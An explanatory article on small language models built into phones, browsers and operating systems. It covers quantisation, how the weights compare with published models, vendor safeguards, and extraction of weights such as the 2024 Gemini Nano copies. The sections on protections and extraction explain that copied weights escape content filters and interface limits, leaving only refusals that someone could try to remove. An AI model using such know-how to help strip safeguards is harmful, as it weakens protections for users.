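# Repurposing and safety removal of language models extracted from phones and browsers

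## The language models that ship inside phones, browsers and operating systems

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next and adding a word or part of one. The best-known language models run in data centres and answer over the internet. Since about 2024, Google, Apple and Microsoft have also installed much smaller ones on people's devices, where they summarise messages, rework emails and describe photographs. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists the usual reasons: the user's text stays on the device, the feature works without a reliable connection, and there are no server charges for each request.

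A *built-in model* is a language model that a vendor installs with a phone, browser or operating system and that runs on the device itself. The vendor intends other software to reach it only through particular features and programming interfaces, which together are called its *sanctioned interface*. People have nonetheless copied Gemini Nano, Google's built-in model, off the devices it came on, and others have retrained small models of this kind or removed their refusals to answer harmful requests. How much this matters for safety depends a good deal on facts such as how large the models are and whether something very similar is already free to download.

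### Weights and quantisation

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) describes how a device uses them. Software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a row of numbers for each one. It then passes those rows through many layers of multiplication by the weights and picks the most likely next token. The surrounding code is fairly generic, and nearly everything particular to a model is in its weights, so anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

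Someone who uses a chatbot hosted in a data centre receives its answers but not its weights. A model that works in flight mode needs its weights stored on the phone. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of its layers for every token, so the phone must hold all of the weights. The vendor can encrypt the file, but the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

The list is also big. Developers commonly keep each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, and at that precision a model with 3 billion weights (engineers say "parameters") takes up 6 gigabytes, half the memory of a well-equipped phone. *Quantisation* means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model needs about 1.5 gigabytes, and at 2 bits about 0.75. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for replacing an original weight $W$ with a rounded one:

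$$\tilde{W} = s \cdot \big(\mathrm{clamp}(\lfloor W/s + z \rceil,\ q_{min},\ q_{max}) - z\big)$$

$s$ is the step size, $z$ shifts the grid of permitted values, and the clamp moves any value beyond the grid to the nearest end. Two bits can distinguish only four values. Apple found that training ran more smoothly when those were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the step than when they were −2, −1, 0 and 1 times the step. With the first set and a step of 0.4, an original weight of 0.3 is 0.75 steps. The nearest permitted value is 0.5 steps, so the weight becomes 0.2.

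Rounding billions of weights makes the model somewhat worse. Apple limited the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so the model could adjust. It also added an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Even so, the on-device model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on a test of following instructions.

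Microsoft rounded its Windows model to 4 bits after training, except for a handful of the 128 weight matrices, which it kept at 8 bits. Before rounding, it applied a mathematical rotation that spreads out unusually large values, which are the hardest to round well. All twelve benchmark scores that Microsoft published for the rounded model were lower than before rounding. The score for everyday physical reasoning fell only from 80.5 to 79.8, while college computer science dropped from 57 to 48 and abstract algebra from 45 to 38. The last two tests have only about a hundred questions each, so the exact size of their drops means little. Still, the copy on the device is slightly worse than the model Microsoft trained, and it is the only copy that anyone can take from the device.

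### The main built-in models in late 2026

On Android, a system service called AICore holds Gemini Nano, and every app on the phone shares the one copy. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, reported in April that Gemini Nano was on over 140 million devices. That is a small share of Android phones, since Google's list of supported devices consists mostly of recent high-end models. The Pixel 9 has the second version of Nano, while the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 have the third. Phones with the fourth version arrived only in August 2026, so the 140 million figure covers only earlier versions. Li, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, named the first of these phones as four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables.

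Chrome also uses Gemini Nano, but downloads it on demand. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the device's graphics chip the first time an AI function that needs the model is called. It then downloads a variant with about 4 billion parameters for a stronger machine or 2 billion for a weaker one. Some machines run the model on the main processor instead, and machines that don't meet the requirements don't get the model. Some functions, such as proofreading, also require an adapter, which Chrome downloads with the model. Each update replaces the whole model, and Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low. Chrome can therefore install or remove a language model without the laptop's owner deliberately doing anything.

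In June 2026, Apple introduced its two current on-device models, which it says were custom-built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of them at a time, in this case between 1 and 4 billion depending on the task. Most sparse models select which parts to use for every token, but a phone's flash storage is too slow to supply new parts at that rate. Apple's model makes one selection for a prompt, loads those parts into working memory, and updates the selection only occasionally while generating text. All 20 billion parameters remain in the device's storage. Only Apple's most capable chips run this model. Its published results are for speech, where Apple reports a more natural synthetic voice and better dictation, both with 1 billion parameters active.

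App developers have been able to use Apple's 3-billion-parameter model since 2025 through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework, and Apple also supplies a toolkit for training adapters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes the model as good at summarising, extracting and rewriting, but "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter Windows model that ships on Copilot+ PCs, a class of computer with a dedicated AI chip. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced the replacement, Aion Instruct, which has 2.3 billion parameters. Microsoft scheduled it for test users from late November 2026 and for ordinary Copilot+ PCs in late January 2027.

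For about a year, the Edge browser ran Phi-4-mini, a model of roughly 4 billion parameters. It needed 5.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Microsoft (2026) conceded that its hardware demands kept it off many machines. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reported that Aion Instruct replaced it on 19 November and runs even on computers with no separate graphics chip.

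Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) describes a much larger model that will also come with Windows, on machines that can run it. The model, Aion 1.0 Plan, has 14 billion parameters and is meant for reasoning and operating other software. Apple's and Microsoft's announcements don't include device counts to compare with Google's.

| Built-in model | Parameters | Context length | Sanctioned interface | Closest published weights |
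|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 (Android) | about 2 or 4 billion | see below | ML Kit GenAI APIs | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B |
| Gemini Nano (Chrome) | about 2 or 4 billion | not stated | Chrome's built-in AI APIs | Gemma family; release not stated |
| AFM 3 Core (Apple) | 3 billion | not stated | Foundation Models framework | none |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (Apple) | 20 billion, 1–4 billion active | not stated | Apple's own features, such as Siri's voices | none |
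| Phi Silica (Windows) | 3.8 billion | 3,500 tokens | Windows AI APIs | Phi-3.5-mini |
| Phi-4-mini (Edge, to November 2026) | about 4 billion | see below | Prompt and Writing Assistance APIs | the same model |
| Aion Instruct (Edge; Windows from 2027) | 2.3 billion | 32,000 tokens | Prompt API; Windows AI APIs | the same model |

Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and it is the hardest of these figures to establish. For Gemini Nano on Android, the software vendor Luciq gives 4,096 tokens in total and 1,024 for any one prompt, but doesn't say which version these limits apply to. Apple trained its 2025 models on sequences of up to 65,000 tokens, though apps can't necessarily use that many. The published Phi-4-mini accepts 128,000 tokens, according to the developer platform Puter, but Edge may well have allowed fewer. Phi Silica's 3,500 tokens come to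 a few pages of text, so a long document won't fit.

### How close the published relatives are

Many developers release model weights for anyone to download. A published model is the *open-weight sibling* of a built-in one if the two belong to the same family or share a design. Most built-in models have a sibling, which can be anything from the identical model to one that shares only the design.

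Microsoft's models are the closest to published ones. While Edge ran Phi-4-mini, Microsoft referred web developers to the public description of the published model. Aion Instruct is also public, under the permissive MIT licence. Phi Silica derives from Phi-3.5-mini, which Microsoft has published, but Microsoft made the derivative specifically for Windows 11 and then compressed it for the AI chip. Microsoft has not announced a release of weights for the larger Aion Plan.

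Google openly states that its newest built-in model, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4, which anyone may download under the Apache licence. Google offers Nano 4 on Android in two sizes, E2B for speed and E4B for harder tasks. Code that developers write for Gemma 4 will run unchanged on Nano 4 phones. Google tunes the built-in version further for speed and battery life, so the two sets of weights probably differ, but the announcement gives no measurements of any difference in behaviour.

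Earlier versions of Gemini Nano are less closely linked to Google's open models. In *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, a developer, Jax (2025), put that question to Chrome's staff. Kenji Baheux, a product manager, replied with a passage from Google's own announcement, which said that Gemma 3n, an earlier open model, was the first built on an architecture that the next Gemini Nano would share. Two models can share an architecture and still have different weights. Google still considered the two similar enough to suggest that developers without a Pixel 10 test their prompts on Gemma 3n. If Gemma 3n was the first open model with that architecture, the second version of Nano, which some phones still run, has no open counterpart in the same sense.

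Chrome's model is harder to identify. In the same thread, Thomas Steiner, also of Google, called the model "an implementation detail" that the browser should choose. Another developer objected that any change of model can break an application built on it. Google's documentation still describes the Chrome variants by approximate size and does not match them to a Gemma release.

Apple is the exception because it has published no weights for either of its on-device models and, although it built the current generation with Google, names no Gemma model as the base. There are open models of about the same size, and Apple compared its on-device model with two of them in 2025. Apple's model scored 67.85 on MMLU, against 66.37 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and 75.10 for Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. Apple's figure matches the 16-bit version of its model. The compressed version that went onto phones scored 64.4,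 slightly below Qwen-2.5-3B. The 2026 model is better than the 2025 one (graders preferred its answers on 45.6 percent of prompts and the older model's on 23.3 percent), but open models have also improved.

### Three kinds of protection

Vendors restrain built-in models in three different ways, and Phi Silica has all of them.

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Microsoft trained the model behind Phi Silica in a repeated process it calls a "break-fix" cycle. Testers look for prompts that produce bad answers, developers train the model to avoid those answers, and the testers try again. Apple trains for safety in several languages and includes safety examples when it trains the adapters for individual features. This training only changes the weights, so a copy of the weights also has the refusals, and anyone who can edit the copy can try to remove them.

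A *content filter* is separate software that checks a model's input or output. Phi Silica's filter checks both. According to Microsoft, it screens for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and app developers can loosen it for each category, but the most severe material always stays blocked. Microsoft does not list malicious code as a category. Apple runs separate "guardrail" models on input and output, and can also list particular words, such as slurs, for special handling. Microsoft plans to supply a moderation model with the coming Windows version of Aion Instruct. Because a filter is not part of the weights, someone who copies only the weights does not get the filter.

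The remaining restraints are *limits set by the interface*. Some of Phi Silica's functions are open only to developers who hold an authorisation token from Microsoft. On Android, AICore gives each app a quota, cuts it off if it uses too much battery over a longer period such as a day, and serves only the app that is open on the screen. Google probably designed these limits to save battery more than to prevent misuse, but they also stop an app from running the model in the background for hours. Google leaves the safety of what an app does with the model to the app's developer.

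These limits apply only to software that uses the official interface. Someone who runs a copy of Phi Silica's weights in their own software doesn't need the token and avoids the filter, so only the model's own refusals remain.

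## Copying a built-in model's weights off the device

In June 2024, copies of Gemini Nano's weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Google had put the model into a test edition of Chrome but had not released the weights. The copies were made by *extraction*, which means copying a built-in model's weights off the device so that they run without the vendor's software. The vendor can't update, restrict or delete an extracted copy.

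### What counts as extraction

The definition requires the weights to leave the device and to run without the vendor's surrounding software. *In-place use* fails the first condition because other software calls the installed model while its weights stay on the device. For example, *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a Chrome extension that checks web content for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents. The extension calls Gemini Nano through Chrome's own interface, partly because a separate model would have required a download of more than 2 gigabytes.

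Vendors also distribute weights themselves. Anyone may download Gemma 4, and Apple's adapter training toolkit gives developers model files under Apple's terms. A developer who ignores those terms breaks an agreement but does not extract the model from a device.

Imitating a model is different from copying its weights. Someone can ask a model many questions, collect the answers and train another model on them. The new model has its own weights and resembles the original only in the areas the questions covered. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of models inside mobile apps, examines model files on phones and distinguishes this from earlier research that imitated online services by querying them.

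Some researchers use "extraction" to mean more than copying a model's weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports a scheme with four kinds of extraction: from an app's package, from a device's memory, through indirect signals, and by querying. Some indirect signals, such as power consumption, can expose how a model is built without yielding its weights. Published success rates may therefore include cases where no weights were copied. The review reports that a tool called DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 percent, but the tool works by modifying how the apps run, so this figure counts models put to a new use whether or not their weights left the app. The review gives separate success rates for taking models out of app packages, at 49 percent of all models and 34 percent of unique ones.

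Some borderline cases test the definition.

| Case | Do the weights leave the device? | Do they run without the vendor's software? | Extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Chrome's model into another profile on the same computer | no | no | no |
| Moving the model to a second computer, where Chrome runs it | yes | no | no |
| Moving it to a second computer and running it in other software | yes | yes | yes |
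| Running it in other software on the original computer | no | yes | no, strictly |
| Copying an encrypted model that nobody can decrypt | yes | no | no |
| Taking working weights from the vendor's installation package | in effect | yes | yes |

A copy in another Chrome profile saves a download at most, and Chrome still controls what the model may do. Running the weights in other software on the original computer falls outside the definition of extraction because nothing leaves the machine. But the person escapes the vendor's filters and limits as fully as with a copy elsewhere, so for questions of misuse this case belongs with extraction.

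"The vendor's software" should mean the browser or operating system that controls the user's access to the weights. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* presents an open-source engine for running language models and names Gemini Nano in Chrome as one of its uses. Someone could run copied weights in an engine that Google wrote. That should still count as running them outside the vendor's software, because the person running a general-purpose engine decides what surrounds the model.

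### Gemini Nano leaves Chrome

By late June 2024, the model was easy to get because Google was distributing it with Canary, the experimental edition of Chrome, which anyone could install. A writer for Android Authority tried Canary on a mid-range PC and watched the network traffic as the browser downloaded the model. Google had an early preview programme for developers, but people outside it soon found they could use the model too.

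Hugging Face users posted two sets of weights, one for the base model, which continues text, and one for a version tuned to follow instructions. Browsertech Digest's newsletter of 25 June 2024, *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API*, mentions coming across "an unofficial dump of the weights". Its author did not know whether Chrome carried the version of Nano with 1.8 billion parameters or the one with 3.25 billion. The newsletter is good evidence that copies were circulating, but it doesn't show whether they worked, because he tested the model only through the browser. There it wrote valid code for simple tasks and sometimes broke off mid-answer.

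A copied model file can be useless. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on mobile AI, distinguishes between accessing a model and recovering one that works. A phone's owner can usually access the files on it, but custom encryption or an unusual file format may still prevent anyone from rebuilding a complete, reusable model.

Chrome's model file is in a format suited to Google's engine, while hobbyists mostly work with a few standard formats, so a Hugging Face user converted the weights to one of those. The first conversion was faulty, and a corrected one followed. Such errors are easy to miss because a converted file can have the right size and number of weights, and even load normally, while a misplaced block of numbers turns every answer into nonsense. Comparing the converted model's answers with the original's reveals the problem.

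The correction is a sign of use, since someone must have examined the first conversion closely enough to find the fault. Download counts on Hugging Face are weaker evidence, because they include automated requests and a person may download a model without running it.

The newsletter's author thought Google would probably publish the weights if it opened the model to websites in the ordinary version of Chrome. Google opened it in May 2026 with Chrome 148. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a developer's account written on the day of the release, notes that the weights were still unpublished. Chrome's model had grown by then. The developer lists a 4.27-gigabyte file for computers with a usable graphics chip and a 2.86-gigabyte file for those without. In August, Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that Google still put the installed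 size at about 4 gigabytes.

The same developer tried to identify the new model. It belonged to the generation of Nano that shares Gemma 3n's architecture, so it might have been Gemma 3n with further training. Asking the model did not help, because its answers sometimes named Gemma and sometimes Gemini 1.0. Comparing the two sets of weights could settle the question, so someone might want a copy for reasons unrelated to misuse. The engine that runs the model is harder to inspect, because Chrome 148 used a closed-source engine by default and left the available open-source one switched off.

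Google can remove the installed model from Chrome at any moment, even while it is answering, and a company's administrator can have it removed by policy, but neither can delete an extracted copy on another computer. The copy also doesn't receive Google's updates, so it keeps its old refusals even if Google improves them. Its abilities stay the same too, so the 2024 copies fall further behind newer models every year.

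### One model, several file sizes

The standard-format copies can be several times the size of the file Chrome downloaded, which makes them look like a fuller version of the model. They aren't, and a short calculation shows why. Take a file of 1.78 gigabytes that holds 3.24 billion parameters, about the size of the larger Nano of 2024. A byte is 8 bits, so each weight gets

$$\frac{1.78 \times 10^{9} \times 8}{3.24 \times 10^{9}} \approx 4.4 \text{ bits.}$$

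At exactly 4 bits per weight, the file would take 1.62 gigabytes. The other 0.16 gigabytes probably hold the step sizes needed to turn the 4-bit codes back into weights, along with some parts of the model stored more precisely. *Chrome Prompt Playground* (Willison, 2024) gives the download size as about 1.7 gigabytes, which matches the total of 1.78 billion bytes if a gigabyte is counted as 2^30 bytes.

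The same 3.24 billion weights take up 13 gigabytes when stored at 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each, and 6.5 gigabytes at 16 bits. These are ordinary sizes for a model of this kind. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.2 3B at 12.8 and 6.4 gigabytes at the same two precisions.

The larger file contains no more information than the small one. Each 4-bit code has one of sixteen possible values, and the conversion looks up the number that the code stands for and records it with more digits. In the earlier example of rounding, an original weight of 0.3 became 0.2. Stored at 32 bits, it is still 0.2, and nothing in the file distinguishes it from a weight that was 0.2 all along. Rounding the 13-gigabyte version back onto the same grid would lose nothing.

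The bigger format is still convenient for training, which changes weights by amounts often much smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in a low-precision format. Training software therefore usually works with 16 or 32 bits per weight. But a 13-gigabyte upload doesn't mean that somebody obtained the model as it was before Google compressed it.

The same calculation is less reliable for Chrome's current model. Dividing 4.27 gigabytes by Google's figure of 4 billion parameters gives about 8.5 bits per weight. But Gemma 3n has more parameters than its advertised "effective" number, and if Nano's figure follows the same convention, the true number of bits per weight is lower.

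### Apple's small system models

Apple's devices contain many small networks and decision trees that are much easier to read than its language model. Each is made for one job and runs in Apple's Core ML framework. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) published a census of these models in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. They collected 1,137 artifacts (model files, compiled bundles and loose blocks of weights) from six Apple system images, an old iPhone and a virtual test phone whose restrictions they had removed.

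The number of separate models is well below 1,137, because Apple ships many of the same files on several products. All 22 self-contained model files from the iPad image, for example, were identical to their iPhone counterparts. The researchers counted 320 model files on the test phone. The largest groups handled speech, ranked search results and managed power, and a smaller group sorted text messages.

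The researchers could read unencrypted learned parameters in 368 of the 1,137 artifacts. They sampled each block of weights and checked whether the contents looked like ordinary numbers. They call 368 a lower bound because the test may have missed readable weights outside the samples. The test may also have wrongly passed some blocks, since in 43 of the 281 that passed, every sampled value was the same. Those 43 blocks account for more than half of the readable data by size. Quantisation gave no protection, because 8-bit numbers are as easy to read as 32-bit ones.

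Being able to read a model's weights did not always mean being able to run it. The researchers examined 855 compiled bundles and converted 155 of them, about 18 percent, to a form that Apple's public developer tools could load and run. Another 566 ran only in their original form through Apple's own system software. The 155 converted bundles still ran on Apple's engine, on a desktop computer, and the researchers assumed, without checking, that they behaved there as they do on a phone.

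A copied model can be incomplete, as happened with the filter for American English text messages. The researchers had the filter's network, but none of the files they collected contained the component that turns a message into numbers. They built a substitute and cautioned that the real filter might give different results. A language model's weights also need the right tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

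The researchers did not redistribute Apple's weights. They sent Apple three reports, one about a crash and two about leaks of internal labels and storage details, and Apple answered that none of them crossed a security boundary. None of the reports concerned the readable weights, so the reply doesn't show whether Apple objects to people reading them.

This census does not cover Apple's main language model. All the weights the researchers inventoried total 763 mebibytes, or about 0.8 gigabytes, and a single model with 3 billion parameters would take up nearly all of that at 2 bits per weight. The most similar model in the collection is an 18-mebibyte one that completes computer code. Apple evidently leaves many small models unencrypted, but it could easily treat a flagship model differently.

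### Apple's and Microsoft's language models

There is no well-documented public case of anyone copying Apple's on-device language model out of the system and running it without Apple's software. Apple has documented the model's size, its training and how the weights are rounded. Independent programs such as apfel use the model in place, so they don't show that anyone has extracted the weights. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that extraction is difficult, because anyone who managed it would have legal reasons to keep quiet. Few people may want to try, since open models of about the same size score about as well.

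There is little reason to extract Phi-4-mini or Aion Instruct from Microsoft's Edge browser, because both models are already published. Extraction would matter more for Phi Silica, whose weights are not public, but no extraction of it is well documented. Its published relative, Phi-3.5-mini, is also much easier to obtain and run.

Phi Silica's preparation for a dedicated AI chip may also be an obstacle, since a copy might be of little use on a computer without that chip until somebody converted it to run on other hardware. Researchers have reversed comparable steps for other models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one system recovered 18 common deep-learning models from compiled programs with 99 percent accuracy. Those models are quite different from a language model with billions of weights, so the result is better evidence that compilation doesn't reliably prevent recovery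 than that Phi Silica would be easy to recover.

Vendors could protect future models more strongly, for example by running part of the model in a hardware compartment that the rest of the system can't read. Public weights from a related model can weaken this defence. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on language models split in this way that recovered disguised private weights by comparing them with the public ones. A vendor with a closely related open-weight model would be more exposed to this attack than Apple, though it would also lose less if its private weights leaked.

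Any such defence has to work against the device's own owner. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on stored models among the more practical ones because the attacker can study an installation they control, without breaking into anyone else's phone. In 2024, an ordinary computer with a test edition of Chrome was enough to copy Gemini Nano's weights.

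## Calling the installed model from other software and building it into products

People can use a built-in model in their own way without copying it. The vendor has already installed the weights and the software that runs them, and another program can send requests to that software. This program takes requests in whatever form suits its users, translates them into calls that the vendor's software accepts, and returns the answers. This is in-place use, and the program adds only an interface that the vendor didn't provide.

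A well-documented example is apfel, a free Mac program that Franz Enzenhofer released in March 2026. By early November, 6,550 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, up from 214 on 3 April. Bookmarks show interest more than use, but few hobby projects get that many.

### What apfel adds to Apple's framework

At first, developers could use Apple's framework only from Swift, Apple's programming language. To query the model from a terminal or a script in another language, they had to write a Swift app first. One such app, apfel, offers the model as a text command, a chat, and a small server that other programs on the same Mac can call.

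The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's web service. Many programs use that format, so their owners can switch them to the model on the Mac by changing the address to which they send requests. The format includes tool calling, in which the model responds with a request to run a function, such as a calculator, and the program runs it and returns the result. Apple's framework has its own format for tool calls, and apfel translates between the two.

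Other developers have built on apfel. Their projects include an agent that reads the user's files, calendar and mail, and a program that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, use Apple's model instead of Claude.

In April apfel's web page said of the installed model that Apple had "locked it behind Siri" and that apfel "sets it free". That was an exaggeration, because apfel reaches the model through Apple's public framework, and every request still passes through Apple's software, including its guardrails. apfel can request looser guardrails, but only through a setting that Apple provides for transforming text. It can't swap in a different model, report how confident the model is in its answer, or produce embeddings, the lists of numbers that search tools use to compare texts.

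The tightest limit at launch was the model's context length of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer combined, or about 3,000 words by apfel's estimate. A 2,500-word document would leave some 500 words for the instructions and the answer. apfel can trim a long conversation in five ways, including having the model summarise the older turns, but trimming always loses some information.

Apple sets this limit and raised it in September 2026. Under macOS 27, the limit is 8,192 tokens on Macs with an M3 or newer chip and at least 12 gigabytes of memory. According to apfel, these Macs run AFM 3 Core Advanced, the sparse model with 20 billion parameters. If so, other developers' software can now use Apple's larger model, as Apple's own features do.

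By then Apple had a rival product. *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK* (2026), a talk from Apple's June developer conference, introduced a command-line tool called fm and a kit for using the model from Python. fm ships with macOS 27 and can run a local server in OpenAI's format. apfel's maintainers timed a single request on the same Mac at 0.35 seconds through apfel and 0.30 through fm, which are close, as one would expect when both use the same model. apfel still has tool calling, which fm lacks, and it runs on the previous version of macOS. But by September Apple officially supported much of what had required an unofficial interface in March.

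### How well the model works this way

*Testing Apple's On-Device LLM*, a post on a personal blog, is the main independent test. Its author spent a week trying 15 kinds of task through apfel on the least powerful Mac that can run the model, a MacBook Air with an M1 chip and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | Seconds | The tester's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out names in a text | 3.8 | found all of them |
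| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 6.6 | perfect |
| Translating into German, French and Spanish | 7.4 | accurate |
| Writing a simple function | 9.4 | clean code |
| Basic mathematical reasoning | 11.5 | showed its working |
| Writing a harder piece of code | 30.5 | correct but slow |

The average over all the tasks was 9.4 seconds, so this laptop would get through about 380 requests an hour. Newer Macs are faster. The timings are more informative than the verdicts, because *Testing Apple's On-Device LLM* doesn't give the number of examples behind each verdict, and "perfect" could rest on a handful of sentences. Still, the pattern fits what Apple says the model is for. It does well at extracting and rewriting text, and long answers take a long time.

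The model also declined to guess when the tester asked about the 2027 Oscars. But apfel's maintainers found that, when pressed for the date its training data ended, it gave October 2023 on one attempt and April 2023 on another.

### Chrome's model in other people's products

Any web page can ask Chrome for an answer from Gemini Nano, and all pages share one installed copy. Some developers have also connected the model to software that runs outside the browser.

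One of them wrote *Umbraco.Community.AI.BrowserProvider*, an add-on for Umbraco, a system for managing website content. The add-on lets the website's server send a job, such as summarising an article, to a browser where someone has the site's editing pages open. Gemini Nano runs in that browser, which returns the text. The site's owner pays no fee per request and needs no AI hardware, because the model runs on the editor's computer. But the feature works only while the editing pages are open in Chrome, on a computer that had about 22 gigabytes of free disk space when Chrome downloaded the model. A site can name another AI provider as a fallback.

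Microlink, a company that uses automated browsers to take screenshots of web pages and extract information from them, runs Chrome's built-in model, Gemini Nano, on its servers. Microlink's *Call Chrome Built-in AI from Node.js without a GPU* (2026) explains that the edition of Chrome made for automation lacks the component that downloads the model. Microlink therefore copies the model from an ordinary desktop Chrome to its servers, where the automation edition loads it. The servers have no graphics chips, but Google also allows the model to run on a CPU with at least four cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

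Microlink uses the model to summarise pages, identify their language and answer questions about them, mostly when its older software finds nothing useful in a page's code. It says this adds no cost because its servers already ran Chrome. That can be true only while the servers have spare processor time, and Microlink gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

Chrome still runs the copied weights, and Microlink can only use what Chrome's interfaces offer, so this isn't quite extraction. Microlink does escape Google's control over updates, because the automation edition doesn't update itself and the copied model stays the same until Microlink replaces it. Microlink correctly points out that the page never leaves Chrome, but this Chrome runs on a company's server, so Microlink's customers don't get the privacy benefit of processing the page on their own devices.

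Anyone with direct access to a built-in model can ask it what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. A language model can't look up its own file name or version, so it outputs whatever its training made likely. If Gemini Nano, Chrome's model, answered "Gemma", the reason could be that its weights are Gemma's, that Google trained both models on some of the same text, or that Gemma generated some of its training examples. Apple's model output made-up dates for its own training in much the same way.

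Finding Google's engine alongside the model wouldn't settle it either, since Google uses that engine for both Gemini Nano and Gemma.

### Calling the user's copy or shipping a file

A developer who wants a small language model in a product can call the one installed on the user's machine, as the Umbraco add-on does, or ship a model file with the product. The file could be an extracted copy of a built-in model, but it could just as well be a published model such as Gemma 4.

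A product that calls the installed model is much cheaper to distribute than one that includes its own. Chrome's larger model file is 4.27 gigabytes, so sending it to 100,000 customers would mean transferring 427 terabytes. A published model of the same size would require the same transfer, but customers can download it from a public site at no cost to the developer. A second model also needs its own memory. Apple-BaseFM, a programming package that can use either Apple's installed model or a downloaded one, recommends Apple's for Macs with 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory.

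A product that relies on the installed model works only where a vendor has put that model. A product built on apfel, for example, needs a Mac with one of Apple's own chips, a recent version of macOS and Apple Intelligence switched on. A model file can also run on Windows, Linux and older Macs if the machine is powerful enough.

The installed model can also change without the developer doing anything. @browser-ai's *Getting Started* describes a package that lets the same code use whichever model the browser has, and lists Phi-4-mini for Edge and Gemini Nano for Chrome. Microsoft has since replaced Edge's model with Aion Instruct, which has little more than half as many parameters. A product that relied on Edge would suddenly have been running on a different model in November, and instructions tuned to the old one might not suit the new one. The interface can change too, according to the Umbraco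 add-on's warning to users. Westphal, in *apple-fm*, another unofficial tool for Apple's model, presents automatic model updates as an advantage. They probably are for a chat program, but they are a risk for a product that expects answers in an exact form.

Developers can at least test for this. In his conference talk, Apple's engineer compared three sets of instructions for a grocery app that predicts a customer's next order. With the shorter ones, the model tended to add items that nobody wanted. With the most detailed one, it added fewer, but it missed more of the expected items and often failed to produce an answer, which can happen when a request exceeds the context length. A developer could repeat this comparison after every update and rewrite the instructions where necessary. But developers can't keep the old model, whereas a model file they ship with the app changes only when they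 change it.

Vendors' filters come with the installed model and can interfere with harmless products. A post on Apple's developer forum, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, describes building an app with snooker results. Apple's guardrails blocked the name of Judd Trump, a professional snooker player. The looser setting didn't help because it applies only to ordinary text, and the app needed structured data. A developer who ships a model file with the app avoids this problem but also loses the vendor's other filtering, and has to supply whatever protection the users need.

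On all these points, an extracted model has no advantage over a published one. Both run on other hardware without the vendor's updates or filters, and both are large files. The published model also has an open licence, and vendors increasingly help people to use it. Google's *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop* describes a free Google tool that serves a Gemma model, three times the size of Chrome's built-in model, to other programs on the same computer in OpenAI's format. Shipping extracted weights would make commercial sense only if a built-in model were clearly better at some task than every published model of about its size.

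None of the products described here ships extracted weights to its users. Despite its name, Apple-BaseFM contains no Apple model and calls the installed one through Apple's own Python kit. Microlink comes closest, with software that lets other companies package the model from their own desktop Chrome. It is unclear from Microlink's account whether they can also get a ready-made package. A company selling a product that contained extracted weights would have good reason not to advertise it, so such products could exist without much public trace.

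### What the licences allow

Apple's rules are spread over several documents. The main one for developers is the Apple Developer Program License Agreement, which they must accept before using Apple's development software. Developers may copy Apple's software only where the agreement allows it. They may not decrypt, modify, reverse engineer or redistribute it, put it on a server, or make derivative works from it. The clause doesn't mention model weights, but it covers macOS, iOS and any other software Apple provides under the programme. Extracting Apple's model and retraining the copy would very probably breach the agreement. The agreement makes an exception where the law overrides these restrictions, as some countries' laws do for certain kinds of reverse engineering.

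Under a separate clause, anyone who uses the Foundation Models framework, or a model reached through it, agrees to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. The developer therefore bears some responsibility for misuse, even though Apple's own filters are running. An older wording of the clause, in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, also required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model, or the app would no longer work with the operating system. AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026) reports that Apple gave AI its own subsection in June, when it also revised the terms for its models.

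This agreement appears to permit using the model in place through the framework, because the framework is meant to let other software prompt the model. A tool like apfel makes it less clear who is responsible. Its developer may have accepted the agreement, but the people who send requests through the tool often have not, and the developer can't see what they ask.

Those people are still subject to Apple's terms for ordinary users. The Apple Intelligence Usage Terms list "automated" use, along with abusive and fraudulent use, among the kinds of unreasonable use that Apple may restrict. Read literally, that would cover any script that calls the model, though Apple can hardly intend this, since its own engineer encouraged developers to write such scripts. The terms also let Apple change or disable any feature without notice, which matters more to someone maintaining a product.

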